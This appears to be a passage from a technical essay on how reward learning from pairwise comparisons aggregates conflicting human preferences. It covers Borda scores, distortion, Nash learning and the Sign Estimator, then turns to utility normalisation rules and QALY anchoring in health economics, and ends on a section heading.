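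The proof, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out, assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score r(y) for each response y. Let D(z) be the chance of drawing response z for a comparison, and P(y, z) the share of comparisons of y with z that y wins. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a share of σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. When we raise r(y) slightly, the training loss changes at a rate proportional to

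D(y) · Σ D(z)·[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]

where the sum runs over all responses z. At the minimum this rate is zero for every y that has some chance of being drawn, so

Σ D(z)·P(y, z) = Σ D(z)·σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda score of y, if we count a response drawn against itself as a tie. The right side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with it. One response therefore has a higher r than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Ernst Zermelo published the equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

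The outcome depends on which other responses the developers include. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. Borda's rule therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, which is how it avoids being a dictatorship. Near-copies can also change the outcome, and language models often produce several paraphrases of one answer. If the sample contains four versions of A instead of one, A's Borda score is 54% and B's is 52%, so A comes first even though everyone's preferences are unchanged. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang correct for this by giving less weight to responses with many near neighbours, but someone has to decide how to measure nearness.

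Many developers replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This seems to clean up noisy data, but it also changes the voting rule. The reward model then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, and A comes first again.

Real reward models compute all their scores with one set of parameters, so the scores can't vary independently. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model of this kind can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. Even scores that can vary independently can't always fit the data. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), the first response beats the second two thirds of the time, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. Each result requires a score gap of ln 2, or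 about 0.69, but the three gaps must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the response where it began. Dong and colleagues prove that a more detailed representation of responses reduces one source of error but can expose more of these cycles. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### Win rates and average utility

A developer who wants to satisfy users on average needs to know which response has the highest average utility. Pooled win rates don't show this, even with only two responses and unlimited data. Suppose annotators compare a response y with one rival. The utility gap in this table is y's utility minus the rival's, in units of the annotators' noise.

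| Group | Chance of choosing y | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people | 44% | −0.24 |
| 10% of people | 99% | +4.6 |
| Average | 49.5% | +0.24 |

The response y narrowly loses, although the average gap favours it. In a hypothetical population where everyone chooses y 49.5% of the time, everyone's gap is −0.02, so the rival has the higher average utility. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the two populations produce the same data, and a larger sample would not distinguish them.

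This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. The minority's gap is 19 times as large as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only about eight times as far from 50%. If the probability rose linearly with the gap, the average win rate would determine the average gap. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any other relationship, two populations can have the same win rate but different average utilities.

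Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) describe the resulting bias in *The Sign Estimator*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed. Standard training then recovers, up to scale, a weighted average of people's utility functions, in which a person's weight is the average variance of her choices. If she chooses y with probability p, the variance of that choice is p·(1 − p), so people with stronger preferences get less weight. In the table, the variance is about 0.25 for a member of the majority and 0.01 for a member of the minority.

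The loss can be arbitrarily large. In another of their examples, 70% of people gain 1 from an option and the other 30% lose M. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons however large M is, so standard training selects it even if M is 1,000.

The average of +0.24 also depends on the assumption that one unit of noise is worth the same to everyone. Suppose the minority is a third as noisy as the majority because its members read more carefully. Their gap is then about 1.5 in the majority's units, and the average gap becomes −0.06. Even if we knew both groups were equally noisy, using noise as a common unit of utility would be a choice of k, as it was for Ana and Ben.

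### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use distortion, a measure from voting theory, to quantify how much average utility a method can lose because it learns only from comparisons. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could attain divided by the average utility the method attains, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 3 means that some population gets only a third of the average utility it could have had.

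Their model assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same consistency β, the inverse of the noise scale. When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for every number of responses, however many people take part.

For β = 5, this is about 2.5. The proof uses a population in which about 2.5% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The rest give the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. The minority almost always picks the special response, and the majority picks it a little less than half the time. With the right group sizes, every response wins exactly 50% of its comparisons against every other. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but the comparisons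 don't distinguish it from them, so a method can only guess which response it is.

Standard reward learning can have higher distortion than this minimum. If training can choose any response, its distortion is at most the square of the minimum, and for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the minimum.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard reward learning |
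|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion rises with β because more consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. If people made no errors, even the best method's distortion would grow with the number of responses.

In practice, developers limit how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour. Under such a limit, the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with β. In the example behind this result, nearly all comparisons involve a response that the original model almost never gives. Fitting those comparisons leads the reward model to rank the two responses that the original model does give in the wrong order, because those two are rarely compared with each other. If the developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion can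 be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β.

These failures occur only when the responses that annotators compare differ greatly from those that the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard reward learning can be when the difference is smaller. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse the standard method with a cap on extreme rewards and view it more favourably.

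The theory also applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. The leaderboard fits a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled votes, so in the worst case another listed language model could be about β times as useful on average as the top-ranked one.

All these figures depend on measuring everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1. Nobody's utilities have to reach either end, but it must make sense to call the majority's 0.01 a hundredth of the minority's 1. If we instead rescaled each person's utilities so that her worst response was worth 0 and her best 1, the majority would value every response except the special one at 1, and the special response would have the lowest average utility instead of the highest. Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero is set. Adding 0.5 to all utilities would reduce a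 ratio of 0.3/0.1 = 3 to 0.8/0.6 = 1.33.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't reduce the comparisons to scores. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy, which may mix several responses. A player's payoff is the chance that people prefer a response from her policy to one from her opponent's, minus the chance of the reverse. Because the game is the same for both players, some policy has an expected payoff of at least zero against every other policy, and the method looks for that policy. With the three responses that beat each other in a circle, the policy gives each response a third of the time. With the 60% and 40% groups, it always gives A.

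Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, even with a limit on how far training can move the model. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. If a person's utilities for y and z are u(y) and u(z), her chance of picking y minus her chance of picking z is at most

2β · [¼·u(y) − ℓ·u(z)], where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

Here ¼ is the slope of the logistic curve at 0, where it is steepest, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. Suppose y comes from the Nash policy, with average utility W, and z from the best policy, with average utility W*. The Nash policy at least breaks even, so averaging over people and responses gives

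0 ≤ ¼·W − ℓ·W*

The ratio W*/W is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), the formula for the minimum distortion. The proof for standard reward learning needs such an inequality twice, which produces the square.

This guarantee limits the worst-case loss but does not recover the missing information. In the example with y and its rival, the rival wins 50.5% of comparisons, so Nash learning always chooses it, even if y has the higher average utility.

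*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the method to assistants that have some information about their users, such as their settings or past conversations. Suppose half of all users value two responses at 1 and 0, and the other half at 0 and 1. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of ½, but a policy that depends on the user's group can reach 1. The paper's algorithm needs one comparison per user and achieves the same distortion bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. The distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members nearly all share a favourite response, as long as the assistant is allowed to give that response.

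Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. For the group with the highest distortion, the algorithm's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The test used the ratings as the measure of welfare, so it assumed that the same rating represents the same welfare for everyone.

### Learning more from each person

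If each annotator compares the same pair many times, the developers can estimate each person's utility gap before averaging the gaps. Even one repetition helps tell the two populations apart. Suppose everyone compares y with its rival twice, and each person's two choices are independent. In the divided population, 0.9·0.44² + 0.1·0.99² = 27.2% of people choose y both times. In the population where everyone chooses y 49.5% of the time, only 24.5% do. But two choices per person reveal only the average and the spread of people's choice probabilities, and populations with the same average and spread can still differ in their average utility gap. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it.

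Two comparisons of different pairs can reveal more if people's utilities have a simple structure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) represents each person by a vector of weights on the features of a response and assumes that every vector has length 1. Under that assumption, one comparison per person identifies the average vector but not how the vectors vary. Two comparisons per person identify their whole distribution.

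Suppose half of one population want longer answers and half want shorter ones, while half of a second population want formal answers and half want informal ones. Any single comparison splits both populations evenly. Now suppose each person compares two pairs of answers, and the longer answer is more formal in one pair and less formal in the other. People in the first population pick the longer answer both times or neither time, while people in the second pick it exactly once.

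This information matters most to developers who don't simply want to maximise the sum of utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but two comparisons per person can identify the distribution of preference types, under suitable assumptions about how the utilities are structured. The assumption that all the vectors have length 1 supplies the common unit, because it treats everyone as caring equally strongly overall.

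Asking people to pick the best of three responses is another way to learn more. For example, all six rankings of A, B and C might be equally common in one population. In another, half the people might rank A first and half rank it last, with each half evenly split between B and C. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both populations, but when people pick the best of the three, A gets a third of the votes in the first and half in the second. Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that, under certain structural conditions, such choices identify the distribution of utilities almost completely. We still can't tell from these choices whether one person's gain is larger than another's, because each person only picks the option that seems best to her.

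Response times may indicate how strongly people prefer one option to another. Federico Echenique and colleagues use the time that annotators take to choose, assuming that people decide faster when the gap in utility is large. This could help to compare the strength of one annotator's preferences across pairs. Comparing two annotators also requires assuming that equal gaps produce equal response times, which fails if one of them reads faster. Like willingness to pay, response times replace the unknown unit of utility with a measurable one that may correspond to different amounts of utility for different people.

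The case for these three kinds of data rests mainly on theorems. Halpern and colleagues survey the proposals and report no measured welfare gains from any of them.

### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues instead keep the usual data, one anonymous comparison at a time, and assume that individual utilities are symmetrically distributed around the average. If the average utility gap between two responses is 0, each positive gap is then as common as the negative gap of the same size, and the win rate is 50%. Raising everyone's gap by the same amount raises the win rate. So one response wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when its average utility is higher.

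Their Sign Estimator uses this fact by changing the training loss. Standard training penalises a reward model more heavily the higher the probability it gave to a wrong prediction. The Sign Estimator instead minimises the number of comparisons the reward model predicts wrongly, using a smooth approximation to that count in practice. With symmetry and enough data, it recovers the ranking of responses by average utility. If utilities are weighted sums of features, and under a further condition on which pairs people compare, it also recovers the direction of the average weights, but not their overall size.

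Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers, they asked the language model GPT-4o-mini how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other, then fitted a utility function to each person's results. They trained reward models on samples of individual choices and compared them with the average of the 200 functions. With standard training, the angle between the learned weights and the true average was 63°, and the learned ranking was wrong for about 12% of the pairs. The Sign Estimator reduced these errors to 41° and 8%. A method that sorts annotators into two groups and fits a reward model to each did better than standard training but worse than the Sign Estimator, although it also used information about which choices came from the same person.

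The improvement is encouraging because the simulated people's utilities didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. But a language model's imitation of 200 people may not reproduce how real people disagree. The method also can't help when a small group has much stronger preferences than everyone else. In the example with y, the distribution is far from symmetric, and the Sign Estimator would rank y below its rival, in line with the 50.5% majority. The average it is meant to estimate also treats everyone's noise as the same unit.

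### Weights and exaggeration

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that developers do know every person's utility function and, again, that utilities are weighted sums of features. It summarises a model's decisions in a list of numbers, called its impact, which records how much of each feature the model delivers compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. This makes it fairly simple to find the model with the highest total welfare, with or without a limit on how much anyone may be harmed. How much each person counts in that total is an input to the calculation, as k was for Ana and Ben in Harsanyi's theorem.

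An objective that depends on strength of preference also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Ben knows that the assistant adds up reported utilities, he can multiply his by ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers can remove this incentive by holding a separate vote on each decision, in which only the direction of a person's preference counts. Letting a randomly chosen person decide everything also removes it. But a vote doesn't measure how much is at stake for each voter. In the example with y, the 90% of people who would vote for the rival because of a gap of 0.24 would outvote the other 10%, whose gap is 4.6.

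## Rules for choosing a zero and a unit

Ana's and Ben's choices don't reveal k, the weight of a unit of his utility relative to a unit of hers. A designer who has no independent grounds for comparing their utilities can still use a rule to set k. Normalisation rules base k on the spread of each person's own utilities. Anchoring rules assign fixed numbers to named outcomes, as health economists do when they set being dead at 0 and full health at 1.

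### Three normalisation rules

Each of these rules divides a person's utilities by a measure of how far apart they are:

- range: best − worst
- variance: √(average of (u − average u)²), the standard deviation
- best minus average: best − average u

The averages count every outcome on the list equally. After the division, the measure is 1 for everyone, so k is Ana's measure divided by Ben's, both calculated on the scales they had before the division. A designer can also fix a zero, for example at each person's worst outcome or at her average, though adding utilities doesn't require one.

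Over A, B and C, all three rules choose B, because Ana's and Ben's utilities are spread out almost equally. We can then add a fourth outcome, D, worth 0 to Ana and −1 to Ben on their earlier scales. Nobody would select D, since Ana likes it no better than C and Ben likes it less than anything else. But including D increases Ben's range from 1 to 2 and leaves Ana's at 1.

| Rule | k over A, B and C | Ana's measure with D | Ben's measure with D | k with D | Choice with D |
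|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | A |
| Variance | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.55 | A |
| Best minus average | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.73 | B |

A has the highest sum when k is below 4/7, or about 0.57. The range and variance rules therefore now choose A, even though Ana and Ben feel the same as before about A, B and C, and D never comes close to winning. Under the best-minus-average rule, D lowers k by less, so B still has the highest sum.

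### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism adds up utilities after normalising them by range. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, accept that this rule violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, because any evidence about how strongly someone prefers A to B must come from how she compares them with something else.

Dhillon and Mertens therefore weaken Arrow's conditions. The main change, as they describe it, lets the overall ranking respond to the intensity of preferences. They prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms. On this view, a rule that avoids dictatorship without outside information about how people's utilities compare must be somewhat sensitive to outcomes like D.

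Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by adding an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's theorem, which does not determine the weights on people's utilities. Under this axiom, if two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between two gambles and everyone else is indifferent, the gambles must be equally good overall. They measure strength on each person's 0–1 scale, so a preference has strength 0.3 if getting the preferred gamble instead of the other is worth as much to that person as a 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of their best outcome instead of their worst.

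Without D, Ana prefers A to C with strength 1 and Ben prefers C to A with strength 1. Impartiality makes A and C equally good, which gives k = 1. Adding D reduces the strength of Ben's preference for C over A to 0.5, so impartiality now applies to a different pair, C and a gamble that gives A with probability 2/3 and D otherwise. Ana prefers the gamble with strength 2/3, and Ben prefers C with the same strength. If the two are equally good, k = 0.5.

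The result depends less on the axiom, which sounds uncontroversial, than on the measure of strength. Karni and Weymark say this measure rests on a normative judgment that people should be treated as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They offer several defences of the measure, such as its simplicity, and admit that all of them are contentious. They also list six earlier derivations of relative utilitarianism. Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo found a counterexample to a result that one of these uses, so nobody yet knows whether that derivation is correct.

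Sen objected in 1970 that the 0–1 scale is only one of several symmetrical systems. Another sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and makes her utilities add up to 1. This gives k = 0.94 over A, B and C, but 0.34 when D is added. Anyone who thinks the 0–1 scale is fair must explain why it is fairer than Sen's alternative.

### Equal say and the variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think we can choose between these systems by asking which gives everyone an equal say (*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*). They develop the idea mainly for someone unsure which moral theory is right, but intend it for people as well. It may even suit people better, since theories, unlike people, perhaps can't be treated unfairly.

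One argument for the variance rule is that equal ranges don't give people an equal say. Suppose there are 100 outcomes. One person assigns a utility of 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half. Another assigns 1 to one outcome, 0 to another and 0.5 to the remaining 98. Their ranges are equal, but the second person is indifferent in most choices between two outcomes, while the first has their full range at stake in about half of them. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.07, so the variance rule gives the second person about seven times as much weight.

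In their own example, one moral theory holds that lying is absolutely wrong. Another counts happy and miserable lives, and its lowest possible value is that of ten billion lives of agony. If both theories are given the same range, telling one lie is as wrong on the first as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the second.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject best minus average, because it treats mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One person is indifferent between nine of them and dreads the tenth, while another is indifferent between nine and longs for the tenth. If both have a range of 1, best minus average is 0.1 for the first person and 0.9 for the second. The rule therefore gives the first person nine times as much weight as the second, whereas range and variance give them equal weight.

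They give two formal arguments for the variance rule. The first starts from the fact that someone who is indifferent between all outcomes has no influence on how a sum of utilities ranks them. We can therefore measure a person's influence by how far her utilities are from complete indifference. Ana's utilities for A, B and C form the point (1, 0.6, 0). The nearest point representing indifference is (0.53, 0.53, 0.53), which repeats her average. The straight-line distance between these points is √3 times her standard deviation, so people have equal influence by this measure only if their utilities have equal variance.

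This depends on how we measure distance. If we use the largest change in any single utility, the distance to the nearest indifferent point is half the range, and the argument supports the range rule. If we add up the sizes of the changes instead, we get another rule, based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider straight-line distance the most natural choice but don't claim it is obviously correct.

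Their second argument uses an idea from voting theory. Suppose we know nothing about what other people want and give one person slightly more weight. This can reverse the overall ranking of two outcomes only if they were nearly tied. The chance that it does is proportional to the utility gap she sees between them, and if the ranking reverses, she gains that amount of utility. Her expected benefit is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and averaging this over all pairs of outcomes gives a multiple of the variance of her utilities. If we count only the chance of reversing the ranking and ignore what she gains, we get a rule that equalises people's average utility gap between outcomes.

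The voting argument assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be a serious contender. That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the group, but we know D can't win. If we leave D out, k goes back to 0.98 and the variance rule chooses B again.

### From random to best

Stuart Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, finds best minus average the most appealing of the rules. An agent with a single utility function tries to move the world from what a random choice would produce to the best result it can reach. Dividing by the difference in utility between the two gives this full improvement the same value for everyone. He finds it harder to see why the worst outcome should matter, and suspects that a rule based on it might invite extortion.

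Yet the range rule does best on his list of formal tests. One test is whether listing the same outcome twice changes anything. A duplicate can't change the best or worst outcome, so the range rule passes, but averages and variances depend on how many times each outcome appears. If D appears five times under slightly different descriptions, best minus average gives k = 0.566 and chooses A. If D appears once and A appears twice, the variance rule gives k = 0.65 and switches back to B. Under these two rules, a designer can therefore change the choice by describing some outcomes in more detail.

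Armstrong also tests whether irrelevant facts change the weights. Suppose the assistant must make one choice if it rains, which matters only to Ana, and another if it is dry, which matters only to Ben. Someone then points out that on dry days a proposal may arrive in blue or black ink, with equal probability. A random policy would choose separately for each colour, and averaging two independent choices halves the variance of Ben's expected utility. The variance rule therefore raises his weight by about 41%, although nobody cares about the ink. The range and the best minus the average don't change. The variance rule avoids this problem if we calculate the variance within each decision and then average over decisions, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer.

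Armstrong later criticised his own favourite in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). A "random" choice is ill defined when one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none. It also includes options that nobody would consider sensible. He proposed to replace it with a random dictator, a person picked by lot who gets what she likes best. For Ana and Ben, this is a coin toss between A and C, which gives each of them 0.5. That is 0.5 less than their best, so k is 1. D makes no difference, because neither would pick it.

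The random dictator causes a different problem when several people agree, because it gives each of them extra weight. Suppose two of three people have Ana's preferences and the third is Ben. A dictator chosen at random picks A two times out of three, so on average each of the two is 1/3 below her best, while Ben is 2/3 below his. Dividing by these distances gives each of the two twice Ben's weight, even though they already outnumber him. Armstrong mentions possible corrections but says they make the weights jump when the data change slightly.

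### Which outcomes belong on the list

A designer might include only the outcomes available in the current decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that this can lead to cycles under any rule that looks only at the spread of utilities. Suppose ten people rank three outcomes:

| People | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Z | Y | X |
| 3 | X | Z | Y |
| 3 | Y | X | Z |

When only two outcomes are available, the rule makes the gap between each person's better and worse outcome the same size, so the decision becomes a majority vote. Y then beats X by seven to three, Z beats Y by seven to three, and X beats Z by six to four. An assistant that normalised each decision separately would therefore have cyclic preferences.

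Separate normalisation also implies that every decision matters equally to everyone who isn't indifferent. If Ana were choosing a new home and Ben only the colour of its front door, the rule would give their preferences equal weight.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend normalising over all the decisions that might arise, weighted by how likely each was before any evidence. This prevents cycles and allows some decisions to matter more than others. But it requires knowing where an outcome lies among everything a person might face, and they acknowledge that people will often know little about this. They regard the rule as a standard for what is right and leave open what procedure people should follow in practice.

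### Exaggeration and intensity

Ben gains nothing by multiplying all his utilities by ten, because normalisation divides them by ten again. But he can still gain by changing the relative sizes of the gaps between them. With D on the list, an honest report gives him k = 0.5 under the range rule, and the assistant chooses A, the worst of the first three outcomes for him. If he claims that D is no worse than A, his range shrinks to 1, k rises to 1 and the assistant chooses B. The same lie works under the variance rule. Armstrong notes that no normalisation is immune to lying unless it ignores preferences that everyone shares or lets one person dictate. He adds that Cotton-Barratt found the variance rule resistant to lying in some circumstances, when a person doesn't know what the others want.

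Ben benefits from lying because his intense preference counts against him under these rules. He dreads D, so the range rule halves the weight of his preference for C over A. Whether this is a defect depends on the rule's purpose, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. The rule might describe how people's utilities really compare. It might depart from the true comparison for the sake of fairness, so that someone with enormously strong preferences can't control every decision. Or it might provide a workable scale where no true comparison exists.

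The case of D counts heavily against the first aim if the list contains only the available outcomes, because adding another outcome to the list can't halve Ben's gain from getting C instead of A. It doesn't undermine the other two aims, since a voting system can be fair without measuring how much voters care. Karni and Weymark take a similar position. They think it implausible that their scales match any objective measure of well-being, but argue that such a measure might have little moral appeal because it would give more weight to people with a greater capacity for well-being.

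### From extremes to anchors

*Fair Utilitarianism* describes the 0–1 scale as giving 1 to a "good" option, generally a person's best, and 0 to a "bad" one, generally her worst. These options differ from person to person. An anchoring rule instead uses the same two outcomes for everyone, so adding another outcome doesn't change anyone's scale.

Ana and Ben must both prefer the same anchor to the other, so A and C can't be used as a pair. Suppose a designer sets D at 0 and B at 1. On their earlier scales, the gap between D and B is 0.6 for Ana and 1.7 for Ben, so k is 0.6/1.7, or about 0.35, and the assistant chooses A. If the designer sets D at 0 and A at 1 instead, both gaps are 1, k is 1 and the assistant chooses B. The scales are now stable, but they depend on which outcomes the designer picked as anchors.

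### Dead = 0, full health = 1

Health economists have used anchors of this kind for decades. They measure treatment benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in a state worth 0.5 counts as half a year in full health. Both anchors matter because the same budget may pay for treatments that prolong life and treatments that only improve it.

Many valuation studies now use discrete choice experiments, in which people pick the better of two descriptions of health. A statistical model like those of Bradley and Terry or Thurstone turns the picks into latent values, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. To put a health state h on the QALY scale, the researchers calculate

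value(h) = [latent(h) − latent(dead)] / [latent(full health) − latent(dead)]

The choices between health states don't determine where dead belongs on the latent scale, so the researchers need further data. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020) compared four ways to collect such data in 349 interviews with members of the British public. Their questionnaire describes health on five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, with three levels each, which gives 243 possible states. They aimed to place the worst of these states relative to dead.

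- On a visual analogue scale, people rated the worst state and dead from 0 to 100. The formula above then converts the ratings, with full health assumed to be 100.
- In a time trade-off, people compared a number of healthy years with ten years in the worst state followed by ten healthy years. Someone who finds t healthy years equally good gives the state a value of (t − 10)/10.
- In choices with durations, each health state lasted one, three, six or ten years and ended in death. A model estimated the value of a year in each state.
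- In the location-of-dead method, people chose between immediate death and ten years in a series of states, to find where they would begin to prefer death. Shah and colleagues took the latent values of these states from an earlier study with different respondents.

In that earlier study, full health had a latent value of 0 and the worst state had a latent value of −9.306. If a person's dividing line falls at −5.776, the formula gives the worst state a value of (−9.306 + 5.776)/5.776 = −0.61. That person would count a year in that state as a loss of about 0.6 healthy years.

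Respondents answered once about their own health and once about the health of a ten-year-old child.

| Method | Worst state, own health | Worst state, child's health |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with durations, standard model | −0.80 | 0.06 |
| Choices with durations, power of ½ | −0.47 | 0.28 |
| Choices with durations, power estimated from the data | −0.23 | 0.19 |
| Location of dead, median | −0.50 | −0.36 |

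The first three rows use the same answers and differ only in how the model relates value to length of time. Relieving an adult of the worst state for a year adds 1.80 QALYs in the first row and 1.23 in the third, while keeping a healthy person alive for another year adds 1 QALY in both. The choice of model can therefore change which of two treatments looks like better value for money. Shah and colleagues nevertheless see broad agreement between the methods, because all four gave higher values for the child than for the adult.

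Individual answers agreed less well. When thinking of themselves, 37% of respondents placed the worst state above dead on the visual analogue scale, but only 23% did so in the time trade-off task and 23% in the location-of-dead task. Only 23% placed it on the same side of dead in all three tasks for both themselves and the child.

Rowen, Brazier and Van Hout (2014), in *A comparison of methods for converting DCE values*, found a similar problem with asthma. In their postal survey, 263 people compared asthma states with each other and compared two severe states with immediate death. When they used the comparisons with death to set the zero, the estimates for the worst state's five symptoms added up to a value of about 0.15 for that state. When they instead fixed the state at its value from a separate time trade-off, its value was about 0.43. Avoiding a year in the worst state therefore gains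 0.85 QALYs with the first anchor and 0.57 with the second. The two models used somewhat different choice data, so the anchor may not explain the whole difference.

Rowen and colleagues also tried two methods that use more of the time trade-off data. One fits a straight line between the latent values and the time trade-off values of ten or more states. The other estimates a single model from both kinds of data. With all 99 states, these methods predicted the average time trade-off values with a mean error of about 0.05, compared with 0.075 for the single anchor at the worst state and 0.093 for the anchor at dead. Their closer match is unsurprising because they were fitted to time trade-off values, and Rowen and colleagues note that the field has no agreed gold standard. An earlier version of their study (Rowen and colleagues, 2011) also included the simplest anchor, which assumes that the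 worst state is equal to being dead.

### States worse than death

The hardest cases are people who think that no state on the questionnaire is worse than being dead. Rowen and colleagues report that they made up 15% of respondents in the British valuation of one questionnaire, but 66% for another that describes milder problems. These people always choose life, so their choices show only that being dead ranks somewhere below the worst state.

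A model that pools everyone's answers can attribute disagreement between people to random error. If 80% of people would always choose life in some state and 20% would always choose death, the model may represent them all as typical people who slightly prefer life and choose wrongly 20% of the time. It would then place the state close to dead, although 80% of respondents may think it much better. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, warn that the standard assumptions fail for some people's choices between life and death, so the zero is probably in the wrong place.

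The location-of-dead method gives no value for these people either. About 23% of Shah and colleagues' respondents preferred the worst state to death when thinking of themselves. Leaving them out gives an average value of −1.08 for that state, and counting them as 0 gives −0.83. Both averages are too low, because these people's values should be positive. The median of −0.50 avoids the problem, since the median respondent did prefer death to the worst state.

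At the other extreme, some people prefer death to fairly mild states. They place death close to full health on the latent scale, so the formula divides by a small number. One respondent's answers implied a value of −8.17 for the worst state. In *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L*, Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2020) used visual ratings to anchor the choices of 1,450 people. They checked how much each person affected the results and tested the effect of excluding the most influential people.

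*Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments* (2013) notes that time trade-offs also have trouble with negative values. In the ordinary version, someone who would rather die at once than live with the illness can't name an equally good number of healthy years, because even zero years is better than the illness. Shah and colleagues gave people more time to give up by adding ten healthy years after ten years of illness. If someone finds four healthy years as good as those twenty years, the state's value is −0.6. Nobody can give up more than all twenty years, so no value can fall below −1. With a longer healthy period, people trade away more time, and the values of severe states change again.

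### What a shared anchor establishes

Health economists have chosen to assign 0 to being dead and 1 to full health for everyone. Suppose Ana and Ben are each indifferent between ten years with an illness and five years in full health. If each values time in proportion to its length, the illness has a value of 0.5 for both. A year of illness is then halfway between being dead and full health for each of them, but that halfway point may not be equally good for both. Ana may love her life when she is healthy, while Ben may find his barely worth living, and the convention assigns 1 to full health in both cases.

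In particular, the anchors don't show that a healthy year is worth as much to Ben as to Ana. Someone who adds their QALYs either assumes that it is or decides to count it equally for both. A public health service may prefer to count it equally so that it doesn't give less treatment to people who enjoy life less. That is a reason to treat Ana and Ben equally, but it doesn't show that their gains are equal, which would take the same kind of evidence as other comparisons between people.

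Even matching the numbers requires everyone to have the same anchor in mind. In the asthma study, "full health" meant having no asthma problems, and Rowen and colleagues doubt whether respondents understood this as full health in general. If Ana imagines having no asthma but still having a bad back, and Ben imagines having no illness at all, they assign 1 to different states.

The decision is harder to avoid when valuing children's health. Adults who imagine a ten-year-old are often reluctant to shorten the child's life, which may explain why they give higher values to a child's illness than to an adult's. In the workshop report *Valuing EQ-5D-Y* (2022), experts disagreed about how best to anchor these values. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods* (2026) compared new values for children's health with earlier Australian ones. When respondents imagined a ten-year-old, the distances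 between states agreed well with the earlier values but the scale did not. The scale agreed better, and the distances less well, when respondents imagined themselves.

Shah and colleagues argue that QALYs for children and adults must be comparable if a single budget covers all patients, whereas a separate budget for children would only require comparisons between treatments for children. They add that complete separation is hardly possible, because a treatment that prevents a child's death also adds the years she will live as an adult.

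## How the zero and the unit change an agent's behaviour

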